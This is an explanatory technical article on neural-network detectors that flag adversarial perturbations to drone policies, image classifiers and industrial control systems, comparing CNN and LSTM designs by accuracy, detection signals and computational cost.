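# CNN and LSTM detectors for adversarial inputs in control systems: accuracy, speed and real-time use

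## What an adversarial detector does in a control loop

An adversarial detector is a program that monitors a machine-learning model's inputs or internal signals and raises an alarm when someone seems to have tampered with them. The monitored model, here called the protected model, may steer a drone, estimate a spacecraft's position or detect obstacles for a car. The detector is often a second neural network, trained to take one input or a short sequence of inputs and output a score for how likely an attack is.

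Two kinds of network are common in this work. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes the same small filters across an image or time series and responds to local patterns such as edges. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. Either can serve as a detector, but in a control system it has to run quickly because the machine keeps moving while the detector computes.

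### One control step

A control step is one cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) illustrates all three with a simulated quadcopter that has to fly 20 metres past obstacles to a goal. The drone senses with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that returns a list of points in space. Software turns the points into a depth image, where each pixel's value represents distance, from 0 at the drone to 1 at 100 metres. A neural network then takes the image and outputs a command, as it would in a drone that steers by camera.

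That network is the policy, the protected model in this case. It learned by trial and error, using a reinforcement-learning method called deep deterministic policy gradient. At each step it takes in recent depth images and the bearing and distance to the goal, then outputs two numbers between −1.5 and 1.5. One sets the forward speed. The other, multiplied by 30, sets the yaw rate, or how fast the drone turns, up to 45 degrees per second. Separate code sends both commands to the simulated drone. The policy takes about 0.05 seconds to decide, and then the next scan arrives.

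The attacker in this experiment sits between the sensor and the policy, and alters the depth image but not the bearing or distance. This is an attack on the observations, one of five targets listed in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The other four are the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself.

The detector runs alongside the policy that flies the drone. It could read the depth image, the activity of a hidden layer, the commands, or a combination. Hickling and colleagues chose SHAP values, which estimate how much each input or hidden unit contributed to one output, in this case the turn command. They reason that a tampered image may look unchanged but still make the policy rely more on noisy pixels and less on the edges of a pillar. Their CNN reads images made from the SHAP values of the pixels, and their LSTM reads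 48 SHAP values from a hidden layer, collected over ten steps. If the detector's score exceeds 0.5, the program stops the drone.

### Adversarial perturbations, FGSM and BIM

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the protected model err. The change usually counts as small if the distance between the clean input x and the altered input x′ stays within a budget ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). For images, the budget commonly caps the change to any single pixel. A model that steers instead of classifying also needs a definition of error. Hickling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it moved the policy's output by at least 1, which is a third of the full range and corresponds to a change in yaw rate of 30 degrees per second.

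It may seem odd that invisible changes can do this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to simple addition. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. If the weights have an average size of m, the sum moves by ε·m·n. Take 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.007: the sum moves by 7, though nobody could see the difference in any pixel. Random noise of the same size does far less, since its pushes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

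x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct answer and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so almost every pixel moves by exactly ε. The computation takes one backward pass through the network, which matters to an attacker who has to keep up with a control loop.

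A guidance policy has no correct label for each image, so Hickling and colleagues use a target action as y. Early work showed that the method works against policies. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes work by Huang and others in which FGSM changes to the screen images of Atari games led trained policies to make poor moves.

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define it as:

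x′₀ = x,  x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip { x′ᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ᵢ, y)) }

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the clipping function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Because BIM recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow curves in the loss that a single large step would overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step, and their rule gives 20 steps when ε is 16 levels. They also printed the altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and fed the photographs to the classifier, which still misclassified a large fraction of them. An attacker therefore does not always need access to the data inside the machine. However, Hickling and colleagues, who worked only in simulation, expect attacks on a drone to be harder to make in the real world.

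The two papers define BIM slightly differently. The drone paper's formula has no clipping, so the twenty iterations used to train its CNN detector could move a pixel by up to twenty times ε. Comparing attack strengths across papers therefore requires checking whether each formula includes clipping.

On the drone, a single bad command did little harm, since the policy recovered at the next step. The team therefore attacked for five consecutive steps at random moments, which cut the share of completed flights from 80% to 35%. Both figures come from flights without the artificial potential field, a safety layer that turns the drone away from nearby obstacles. With the layer on and no attack, the drone completed 97% of flights, so comparing 97% with 35% overstates the effect of the attack.

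### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. An adaptive attacker also knows the defences in place, here the detector, and designs the attack to get past them.

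Black-box attackers are weaker, but they can still compute a perturbation on a substitute model and use it against the real one, or query the real model directly. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

In the drone experiment, the attacker has white-box access to the policy but does not take the detector into account. Carlini and colleagues regard success against such an unaware attacker as a bare minimum, since it does not show how well the defence will work once attackers learn of it.

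### Spoofed and replayed data

Drones and industrial plants also face attacks that don't use gradients. An intruder can inject false sensor readings, replay old ones, intercept messages on a radio link or flood the link with traffic. Programs that look for these attacks are called intrusion detectors. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks*, trained one that sorts drone telemetry into normal data and those four kinds of attack. Researchers use the term "attack detection" for both intrusion detection and the detection of adversarial inputs, and often use the same CNNs and LSTMs for both, so it is easy to mistake a result from one field for a result from the other.

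A detector that has learned the traces of FGSM has little to go on when an attacker replays a recording, because the recording is genuine data. Kurakin and colleagues mention the case of someone who holds a photograph of an authorised user up to a face-recognition camera. The image carries no computed noise, and the model recognises the face correctly. The deception lies in when and where the picture was taken. A perturbed depth image presents the opposite problem, since it can arrive on time, from the right sensor, with every value in its normal range, and so pass any check on message timing or plausible readings. A high score on replayed telemetry is therefore no evidence that the same network would catch BIM. NIST draws a similar distinction and leaves attacks on the platform around a model to traditional cybersecurity.

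The two problems overlap when an intrusion detector is itself a neural network, because adversarial perturbations can then target it. Panda and Guo used a generative network to alter the features of known attacks until their own classifier classified them as normal telemetry. They trained another network to detect the altered samples and so protect the intrusion detector.

### Counting the errors

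A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Its accuracy is the share of all inputs that it labels correctly.

Papers often report accuracy in the abstract, but it is the figure that leaves out the most information. Hickling and colleagues tested their CNN detector on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked states and reported an accuracy of 80%. The table shows two hypothetical detectors that would both score 80% on such a test.

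| | Attacked inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Clean inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 700 | 100 | 70% | 10% | 80% |
| Detector B | 900 | 300 | 90% | 30% | 80% |

Detector B catches more attacks, but it would also halt a drone on almost a third of clean steps. Real flights consist mostly of clean steps, so most operators would choose a detector by its false alarm rate. Hickling and colleagues give no column of false alarm rates, and one of their tables labels accuracy "detection rate", so readers have to check the test procedure to learn what the 80% is a percentage of.

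Detection rates also depend on which inputs count as attacked. By their own measure, Hickling and colleagues found large changes of course in only about 61% of attacks. The remaining attacked states are still labelled "attacked", so missing them counts against a detector even though those attacks did little harm. Hickling and colleagues point out that an earlier paper by Lin and others reached a detection rate above 99% but left unsuccessful attacks out of the count, so the two results are hardly comparable.

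### Detecting an attack and resisting one

The main alternative to a detector is a hardened model, one trained to give the right output despite the perturbation. The oldest method is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a classifier of handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the hardened classifier did fail, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so its output would not have warned a user. NIST adds that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean data.

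By contrast, a detector reports the attack and leaves the policy unchanged, so engineers can add it to a finished system without retraining. But it does not correct the decision, so the drone still has a bad turn command, and Hickling and colleagues concede that stopping is the only real recourse after an alarm. NIST cites research showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that withstands them, and notes that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods.

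Some designs try to both detect an attack and correct its effects. *ASGARD* (2026) presents a guard for drones whose commands an attacker corrupts on the way to the motors. An LSTM reads the drone's recent states and executed commands, and is trained partly to classify the attack. The guard then sends the motors a replacement command that matches, as closely as it can, what the control policy would have produced without interference. Because the guard changes commands itself instead of only raising an alarm, a wrong correction goes straight to the motors.

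### Enough evidence, early enough

A detector in a control loop needs enough evidence to raise a reliable alarm, but it must raise the alarm while there is still time to act. Both drone detectors show this conflict. The CNN uses SHAP values for every pixel, which give it a detailed picture of each decision, but Hickling and colleagues needed more than 13 seconds to compute them for one step, and much of the flight is over by then. The LSTM uses only 48 values per step. These are quick to compute, but each carries little information, so the LSTM reads ten steps together. Ten steps last at least half a second, because the policy alone takes 0.05 seconds per step.

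The attack lasts five steps, so it never fills more than half of the LSTM's ten-step window, and when the first altered image arrives, the other nine steps are all clean. If the detector waits for more attacked steps, its alarm is more certain, but the drone carries out more bad commands in the meantime. A shorter window would hold less clean history, but it would also give the detector less to compare against. How long the detector can safely wait depends on the drone's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. At its top speed of 1.5, assuming the unit is metres per second, the drone covers 75 centimetres in half a second.

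## Choosing the signal the detector reads

The two drone detectors differ in speed mainly because they read different signals, so an engineer has to choose the signal before comparing networks. The usual candidates are the raw input, hidden-layer activations, the path an input takes from layer to layer, and attributions such as SHAP values. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Some of these signals depend on having classes, but a steering policy outputs numbers instead.

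The signals also become available at different times in a control step. A detector that reads the raw input can start when the protected model does. One that reads a hidden layer must wait until the model has computed that layer, and one that reads attributions must wait for the output, because attribution methods work backwards from it.

### The raw input

The detector can receive the same image or sensor reading as the protected model. This needs no preparation and no access to the model's internals, so it also works for a model whose supplier keeps the weights secret. The detector may notice an attack because the added noise has a structure that ordinary images lack, such as the equal-sized pixel shifts of FGSM.

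Detectors that read only the image can miss attacks they were not trained on. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) tested one that looks for departures from the statistics of natural scenes. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two standard sets of small photographs, it labelled 85% to nearly 100% of inputs correctly when the training and test attacks were the same. When trained on FGSM alone, it still scored 92% to 94% on BIM and another close relative of FGSM, but only 51% to 60% on five other attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 50%, because half of the test images were clean. On four of those five attacks, it caught no more than about 10% of the images that fooled the classifier.

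That detector had learned patterns specific to one family of attacks. It could still serve as a first filter that needs little computation, but an attacker can get past it by switching to a different attack algorithm, even without knowing the detector exists.

### Hidden activations

A hidden activation is the output of one unit inside the protected model. Even a small change to the image must alter some of these activations to change the model's answer. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built a detector on this idea in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, and many later designs start from theirs.

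They first trained a classifier normally and froze its weights. They then generated an attacked version of each training image, so that half the set was clean and half was attacked. Finally, they attached a small convolutional network to one layer of the classifier and trained this network to output the probability that the input was an attack. In operation, the classifier computes that layer anyway, so the only extra work is running the small network.

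Metzen and colleagues tried attaching the detector at several positions in a 32-layer residual network that classified CIFAR10 images with 91.3% accuracy. Against FGSM and BIM, a middle layer worked best, which they attributed to that layer combining fairly abstract features with full spatial resolution. Against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly pushes an image towards the nearest class boundary, the deepest position they tried worked best.

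In this study, "detectability" means the detector's accuracy on a test set in which half the inputs were attacked, not its detection rate. The most damaging attacks were also the easiest to detect. Detectability was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%.

On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with a different classifier (VGG16), accuracy was at least 85% with one exception. The detector did no better than chance against a weak version of BIM that limits the total size of the change instead of the change per pixel. A detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack recognised the weak one with 78% accuracy. The activations therefore contained evidence that the first detector had not learned to use, so a poor result doesn't prove that a signal is useless.

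Later work disagrees about which layer to read. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reported that a detector on the first layer caught 99.0% of attacks. It also gives a "false positive rate" of 99.1%, presumably a slip for the share of clean inputs labelled correctly. By contrast, *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found the deepest layers most informative. Its detector learns differently, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it) to model the clean activations at each layer. It then checks whether a new input has the same characteristics.

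Noise also affects the choice of layer. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) examines detectors that read the features at the layer where an operator splits a network between machines. Detection worsened noticeably as noise increased when the split was at layer 20, but remained stable at a deeper layer. The paper's explanation is that early layers hold low-level features, which are more sensitive to noise. A first-layer result from clean photographs may therefore not hold for a drone with a noisy sensor, so it makes sense to test several layers of the protected model with realistic noise.

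Activations are also numerous. According to *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*, the detector of Metzen and colleagues reads about 16,000 values. The paper instead condenses the hidden layers into 176 measures of how unusual the activations are. On CIFAR10, this method detected 96% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 7% of clean ones. With fewer inputs, the second network can be simpler, but computing the 176 measures adds to the detection time.

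All of these detectors are vulnerable to adaptive attackers. When Metzen and colleagues attacked their own detector and the classifier together, the detector performed close to chance at some settings.

### The path through the layers

Layer-path detectors follow an input's activations through the whole model rather than reading a single layer. An attacked image of a cat still looks like a cat, so in the early layers its activations lie close to those of other cats. If the classifier labels it a dog, its activations must at some point have moved away from those of cats and toward those of dogs.

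One way to record this journey is to measure distances to class centres:

1. Run clean training images through the model and, at each chosen layer, compute a representative point for every class.
2. Run the new input through the model and save its activations at the same layers.
3. At each layer, measure the distance from the input to every class's representative.
4. Pass the full list of distances to a detector that has trained on clean and attacked examples.

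Suppose a model has three layers and two classes, cat and dog. Across the layers, a clean cat image might lie at distances 3, 2 and 1 from the cat centre and 4, 5 and 6 from the dog centre. An attacked cat image might start at the same distances, 3 and 4, but end at 5 from the cat centre and 1 from the dog centre. Its last-layer distances alone would look like those of an ordinary dog, but a detector can spot the attack from how the distances change across the layers.

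Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, applied the method to a face-recognition network with 500 identities. They took activations from 16 blocks and averaged each over the image, so every face produced 16 × 500 = 8,000 distances. They tried representing each class by its centroid, which is the class average, and by its medoid, which is its most central actual example. They also compared Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which considers only the direction of vectors.

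The detector was either a plain network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which takes in all the distances at once, or an LSTM with a state of the same size, which reads them layer by layer. Massoli and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random attacked input higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The table gives their averages over BIM, a variant of BIM with momentum, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong identity, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong identity.

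| Attack type | Distance (to medoids) | Plain network, AUC | LSTM, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Euclidean | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| Targeted | Cosine | 0.832 | 0.960 |
| Untargeted | Euclidean | 0.775 | 0.794 |
| Untargeted | Cosine | 0.664 | 0.819 |

The LSTM does best in every row, but its lead depends heavily on the signal. For targeted attacks, the lead is 0.032 with Euclidean distance and 0.128 with cosine distance, mostly because the plain network performs poorly with cosine distance. Testing only cosine distance would therefore greatly overstate the LSTM's advantage. When each network uses its best setting, the lead is 0.044 for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

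Massoli and colleagues also tested both detectors on a kind of attack that was not in their training data. The attack alters a face image until the features a network extracts from it resemble those of another person. The two detectors performed almost equally on targeted attacks, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.98. On untargeted attacks, even the best LSTM reached only 0.70.

Untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks were also hard to detect, with a best AUC of 0.615. Massoli and colleagues suggest that these attacks barely change the distances because they stop as soon as any wrong label appears.

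The LSTM in this experiment reads a sequence of 16 stages from one image's passage through one network, so it can give a score after a single image, whereas the drone LSTM needs ten control steps. The face-recognition result therefore supports using an LSTM on ordered layers, but it is not evidence that memory across control steps improves detection.

Class centres raise a practical problem for controllers, because a policy that outputs a speed and a turn rate has no classes. The detector of Karkar and colleagues avoids them. It is designed for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction r to the activations it receives. For every block the detector takes two numbers, where d is the number of values in r and **1** is a vector of ones:

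‖r‖² / d  and  cos(r, **1**)

The detector reads two numbers from each block of the network. One measures how much the block changes its input, and the other roughly indicates the direction of the change. A network with 16 blocks yields 32 numbers, which go to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. After training on FGSM alone, this detector scored between 73% and 96% on the other attacks, with false alarm rates below 10%. The image-only detector scored near chance in the same test.

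Karkar and colleagues took 66 seconds to extract these features on a Tesla V100 graphics card, compared with 110 seconds for a competing method that fits a statistical distribution to the activations. The 66 seconds cover a whole dataset and include generating the attacks, so they are not an estimate of the time per control step.

They also found that the signal depends on how the protected model was trained. When they trained the CIFAR10 classifier to change its inputs as little as possible from block to block, the rival detector gained 8.3 percentage points on average. This requires retraining the model, which gives up one of the main advantages of a separate detector.

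Layer paths can also replace the classifier's output. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare an input's path with the typical path of each class and use the match for both detection and recognition. Their recognition method correctly classified 44.17% of attacked images, compared with 52.94% for adversarial training, but it did better on clean images. These percentages measure recognition, so they are not comparable with detection rates.

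### Predicting late layers from early ones

Layer regression reduces the path through the layers to a single prediction error. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) starts from the observation that an attack changes the early layers little and the late layers a lot, because the attacker can alter the input only slightly but has to change the output.

They train a small regression model g to predict late activations from early ones. If h₁ stands for the early activations and h₂ for the late ones, the detector's score is the size of the error:

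e(x) = ‖h₂(x) − g(h₁(x))‖

On a clean input, g's prediction is close to the real late activations. On an attacked input, the early activations still look nearly normal, so g predicts roughly what a clean input would have produced, and the real late activations are far from that prediction. The method does not use classes, and Mumcu and Yilmaz present it as suitable for any architecture and for images, video and audio.

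The regression needs little computation. If g is linear and each layer supplies 256 values, one prediction takes 65,536 multiplications, and the protected model has already computed both sets of activations. Mumcu and Yilmaz call the method efficient enough for real-time processing. On a drone, that depends on the computer and the length of the control step, so an engineer would have to time the regression on the flight hardware with the policy running.

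*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2024), an earlier preprint on layer regression, reports an average detection performance of 97.6% across 672 combinations of attack, dataset, model and defence, against 82.9% for the next best method. An average over so many cases can hide a bad result on the one attack that matters. The method may also be less accurate on small policies, because a network with only a few layers gives the perturbation less room to grow between the early layer and the late one.

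Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, make the related but narrower assumption that an attack produces a few large jumps between neighbouring layers, not a gradual drift. Their detector combines a score for these jumps with a score for how unstable the output becomes under small alterations. It needs only clean data for fitting and calibration, so it can't overfit to a developer's choice of attacks.

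### Attributions and the Shapley value

SHAP values are estimates of the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the n features in a set N, and the winnings are the model's output. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a subset S have their actual values and all others have reference values, such as those of a blank image. The Shapley value of feature i is:

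φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The factor before it weights each change so that the sum is the average change over all the orders in which the features could be added.

Take a toy steering rule that turns right with strength max(0, 2a − b), where a is the closeness of an obstacle on the left and b the closeness of one on the right. The reference is open space, a = b = 0, and the drone now sees a = b = 1. The four possible subsets give these outputs:

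- neither feature: 0
- a only: 2
- b only: 0, because the rule cuts off negative values
- both: 1

Adding a first raises the output by 2, and adding it after b raises the output by 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Adding b first changes nothing, and adding it after a lowers the output by 1, so its value is −0.5. The two values sum to 1, the full change in output from the reference.

The exact formula needs four evaluations for two features, and each further feature doubles the number. For 48 features it needs 2⁴⁸ evaluations, or about 281 trillion. DeepSHAP avoids this by approximating the contributions, which it passes backwards through the neural network. It first runs the reference and the actual input through the network and records how much each unit changes between them. At a weighted sum, each input receives its weight times its change. At a non-linear step, the method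 multiplies the contributions by the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. It continues layer by layer until it reaches the features of interest. It usually repeats the whole calculation for several reference inputs and averages the results.

In the toy rule, the sum 2a − b rises from 0 to 1, with a contributing 2 and b contributing −1. The cut-off at zero leaves this change of 1 as it is, so the ratio is 1 and the contributions remain 2 and −1. They add up to the right total, but the exact values were 1.5 and −0.5. The two results differ because DeepSHAP does not account for b having no effect on its own.

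DeepSHAP needs more computation the more layers it has to trace contributions through. Explaining an output in terms of pixels means going back through every layer for each reference and each output, while explaining it in terms of the last hidden layer uses only the final set of weights. If the model's output is a plain weighted sum of that layer, the approximation is exact, and a unit's contribution is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation over the references.

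*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) uses SHAP values from the last hidden layer, where they take less computation. The CIFAR10 classifier has 64 units in that layer and ten classes, which gives 640 values per image. A second classifier, for MNIST handwritten digits, gives 1,280. A plain network with three hidden layers takes these values as input and labels the image clean or attacked.

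Fidel and colleagues base their reasoning on the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Wheels and windows are robust features of a car because a small perturbation can't remove them. Classifiers also rely on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the class well but are easy to alter. An attack should change these patterns but not the wheels, so the decision would rest on an unusual mix of the two kinds of feature. They show one attacked image of a car in which the SHAP values keep part of the pattern typical of cars and take on part of the pattern typical of cats. They describe their interpretation of this image as speculation.

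The detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR10 and 0.967 on the digits. When each attack in turn was left out of training and used for testing, the overall AUCs were 0.965 and 0.973, so unfamiliar attacks barely affected detection. However, the experiments included only attacks that produced the intended wrong class. Karkar and colleagues also counted failed attacks, which makes their test harder.

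It is less clear that the SHAP values themselves account for the detector's performance. With fixed weights and references, the 640 values are computed entirely from the 64 activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack. They may put it in a form that is easier to learn from. Training the same detector on the 64 activations would test this, but Fidel and colleagues do not make that comparison. The same control would be worth running for the drone LSTM and its 48 SHAP values.

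Gradient saliency takes less computation to give an attribution for every pixel. It is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel and needs only one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues stacked the saliency map on the image and trained a CNN on both to detect mismatches between the image and the pixels that drove the decision. On CIFAR10 they detected 91% to 98% of attacks, depending on the method. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet they detected 84% to 94%, and 7% to 11% of clean images triggered false alarms. At ten control steps per second, a 7% false alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every 1.5 seconds of normal flight.

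The table compares the signals by size, extra passes through the protected model, and main known weakness. A backward pass to the pixels takes roughly as much computation as running the model once more.

| Signal | Values per input | Extra passes through the protected model | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 3,072 for a CIFAR image | None | Near chance on many unfamiliar attacks (Karkar and colleagues) |
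| Hidden activations | About 16,000 (Metzen and colleagues) | None | Best layer varies with the attack; early layers can be sensitive to noise |
| Distances to class centres | 8,000 (Massoli and colleagues) | None | Needs classes; weak on untargeted attacks |
| Size and direction of each block's correction | 32 for 16 blocks (Karkar and colleagues) | None | Accuracy down to 73% on some unfamiliar attacks |
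| Layer-regression error | 1 (Mumcu and Yilmaz) | None | Relies on late layers changing much more than early ones |
| SHAP values of the last hidden layer | 640 or 1,280 (Fidel and colleagues) | Backward through the final weights only | May add nothing to the activations |
| SHAP values of the pixels | One per pixel and output | One full backward pass per reference and output | More than 13 seconds per step on the simulated drone |
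| Gradient saliency with the image | Twice the image | One full backward pass | False alarm rate of 7% to 11% on larger photographs (Zhang and colleagues) |

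## How convolutional and recurrent detectors compute, and what each costs

The signal determines the shape of the detector's input, which narrows the choice of network. The drone CNN takes SHAP values as an image, while the drone LSTM takes them as a short time series, which would also suit a CNN whose filters run along time.

### Filters on an image

A filter in a 2D convolution is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The network places the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the products and a constant b. It then shifts the grid by one pixel and repeats. For an image x, the output at row i and column j is:

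y(i, j) = b + Σ w(c, u, v) · x(c, i + u, j + v)

The sum runs over the image's channels c and the grid's rows u and columns v. The filter uses the same weights across the whole image, so it responds to a pattern learned in one corner wherever that pattern appears.

A filter with 8 in the centre, −1 in the eight cells around it and bias b = 0 outputs 0 over a blank wall. It also outputs 0 over a wall that recedes evenly, because the higher neighbours on one side cancel the lower ones on the other. If an attacker raises a single pixel by ε, the output at that pixel becomes 8ε. A 2D convolution is therefore suited to detecting attacks that leave a spatial texture, such as pixel noise or SHAP values that no longer follow the edges of a pillar.

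Hickling and colleagues give their CNN detector five SHAP images, with positive values in one colour channel and negative values in another. Six convolutional layers process each image separately. Between pairs of these layers, pooling shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Five fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every unit, then produce the score. Only these layers can compare one step with the next.

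### Filters along time

A 1D convolution slides its filter along a time series. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, use a causal version, which reads only the present and the past, as a control loop requires. With several channels and a constant, it is:

y(t) = b + Σ w(c, i) · x(c, t − d·i)

The channels c may be sensors or hidden units, and i runs from 0 to k − 1 for a filter of length k. The dilation d is the spacing between the steps that the filter reads, which is 1 in an ordinary convolution.

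Suppose the filter has two weights, 1 for the current reading and −1 for the previous one. On the readings 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 it outputs 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, with the peak where the jump occurs. Short filters are good at finding local changes like this. If the attacker instead raises the reading by 0.1 at every step, each output is 0.1, which sensor noise may well hide. With a dilation of 8, the same two weights compare readings eight steps apart and output 0.8.

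Stacking layers also lets the network cover more time steps. Four layers of three-step filters cover 9 steps, or 31 if the dilation doubles from layer to layer (1, 2, 4, 8). Bai and colleagues call this kind of dilated network a temporal convolutional network (TCN). Inputs older than the steps it covers don't affect its output.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2018), in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran into a second limit because their network convolved each sensor's readings separately and combined the sensors only in its last layer. In one attack on the small working water-treatment plant that supplied their data, the intruder froze a tank's level reading at 700 mm and kept the inlet valve open for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. A steady level and an open valve are each normal, but together they are suspicious. The researchers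 added a fully connected layer in front of the network to mix the sensors earlier. They also added each reading's change since an earlier moment as an input, which improved detection slightly.

### The LSTM cell

An LSTM has no fixed span. At each step it takes the new input xₜ and two vectors from the previous step, the output hₜ₋₁ and the memory cₜ₋₁. It then computes:

- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
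- input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- candidate: gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
- new memory: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- new output: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory is passed to the rest of the network.

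If the cell adds the same drift of 0.1 to its memory at each step, a forget gate of 0.99 lets the memory reach about 4 after 50 steps, which is easy to tell from noise. With the gate at 0.9, the memory levels off at 1. An LSTM can therefore add up weak evidence over many steps, provided training finds weights that keep the gate close to 1.

The drone detector uses its LSTM to find sudden changes in the 48 SHAP values, which Hickling and colleagues expected an attack to cause. The short filters of a 1D CNN can also find sudden changes along time, but Hickling and colleagues did not try one, so their experiment does not show whether the task needs recurrent memory.

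### Parameters and multiplications

An LSTM with D inputs and H units has four blocks of weights, one for each gate and one for the candidate. Each block connects D + H values to H units and has H constants, which gives:

parameters = 4H(D + H) + 4H

The drone LSTM has 48 inputs and 100 units, so it has 4 × 100 × (48 + 100) = 59,200 weights and 400 biases, or 59,600 parameters in total. It uses each weight once per step, so ten steps take about 0.59 million multiplications. The entry-by-entry products add only 3,000.

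A 2D convolutional layer with F filters of size k × k on C channels has F(Ck² + 1) parameters, but it uses every weight again at every pixel. For P pixels:

multiplications = P · F · C · k²

Hickling and colleagues do not state how many filters their CNN has, so this estimate assumes 16 filters of 3 × 3 in the first layer. The five images have 163,840 pixels in total, each with two channels. The layer has only 304 parameters but needs 163,840 × 16 × 2 × 9, or about 47 million, multiplications, which is 80 times as many as the LSTM needs. A second layer of 16 filters, applied to the first layer's 16 outputs at full resolution, would need another 377 million.

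It would be easy to conclude that convolution is the expensive operation. The table also gives each type of layer the other's input.

| Layer | Input | Parameters | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 100 units | 10 steps of 48 values | 59,600 | 0.59 million |
| 1D convolution, 100 filters of length 3 | 10 steps of 48 values | 14,500 | 0.14 million |
| 2D convolution, 16 filters of 3 × 3 | 5 images of 32,768 pixels, 2 channels | 304 | 47 million |
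| LSTM, 100 units | The same 5 images, one per step | 26 million | 131 million |

On the small input, the convolution needs about a quarter as many multiplications as the LSTM. Adding a second 1D layer of the same width raises the total to 0.44 million, still below the LSTM. On the images, the LSTM needs almost three times as many multiplications as the single convolutional layer, but fewer than two such layers. The 80-fold gap between the drone detectors' layers therefore comes mostly from input size, which is 480 values for one and 327,680 for the other.

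Parameter counts are still useful for checking whether the weights fit into a small computer's memory. The 304-parameter layer needs by far the least memory for its weights of any layer in the table.

### Why these counts do not settle speed

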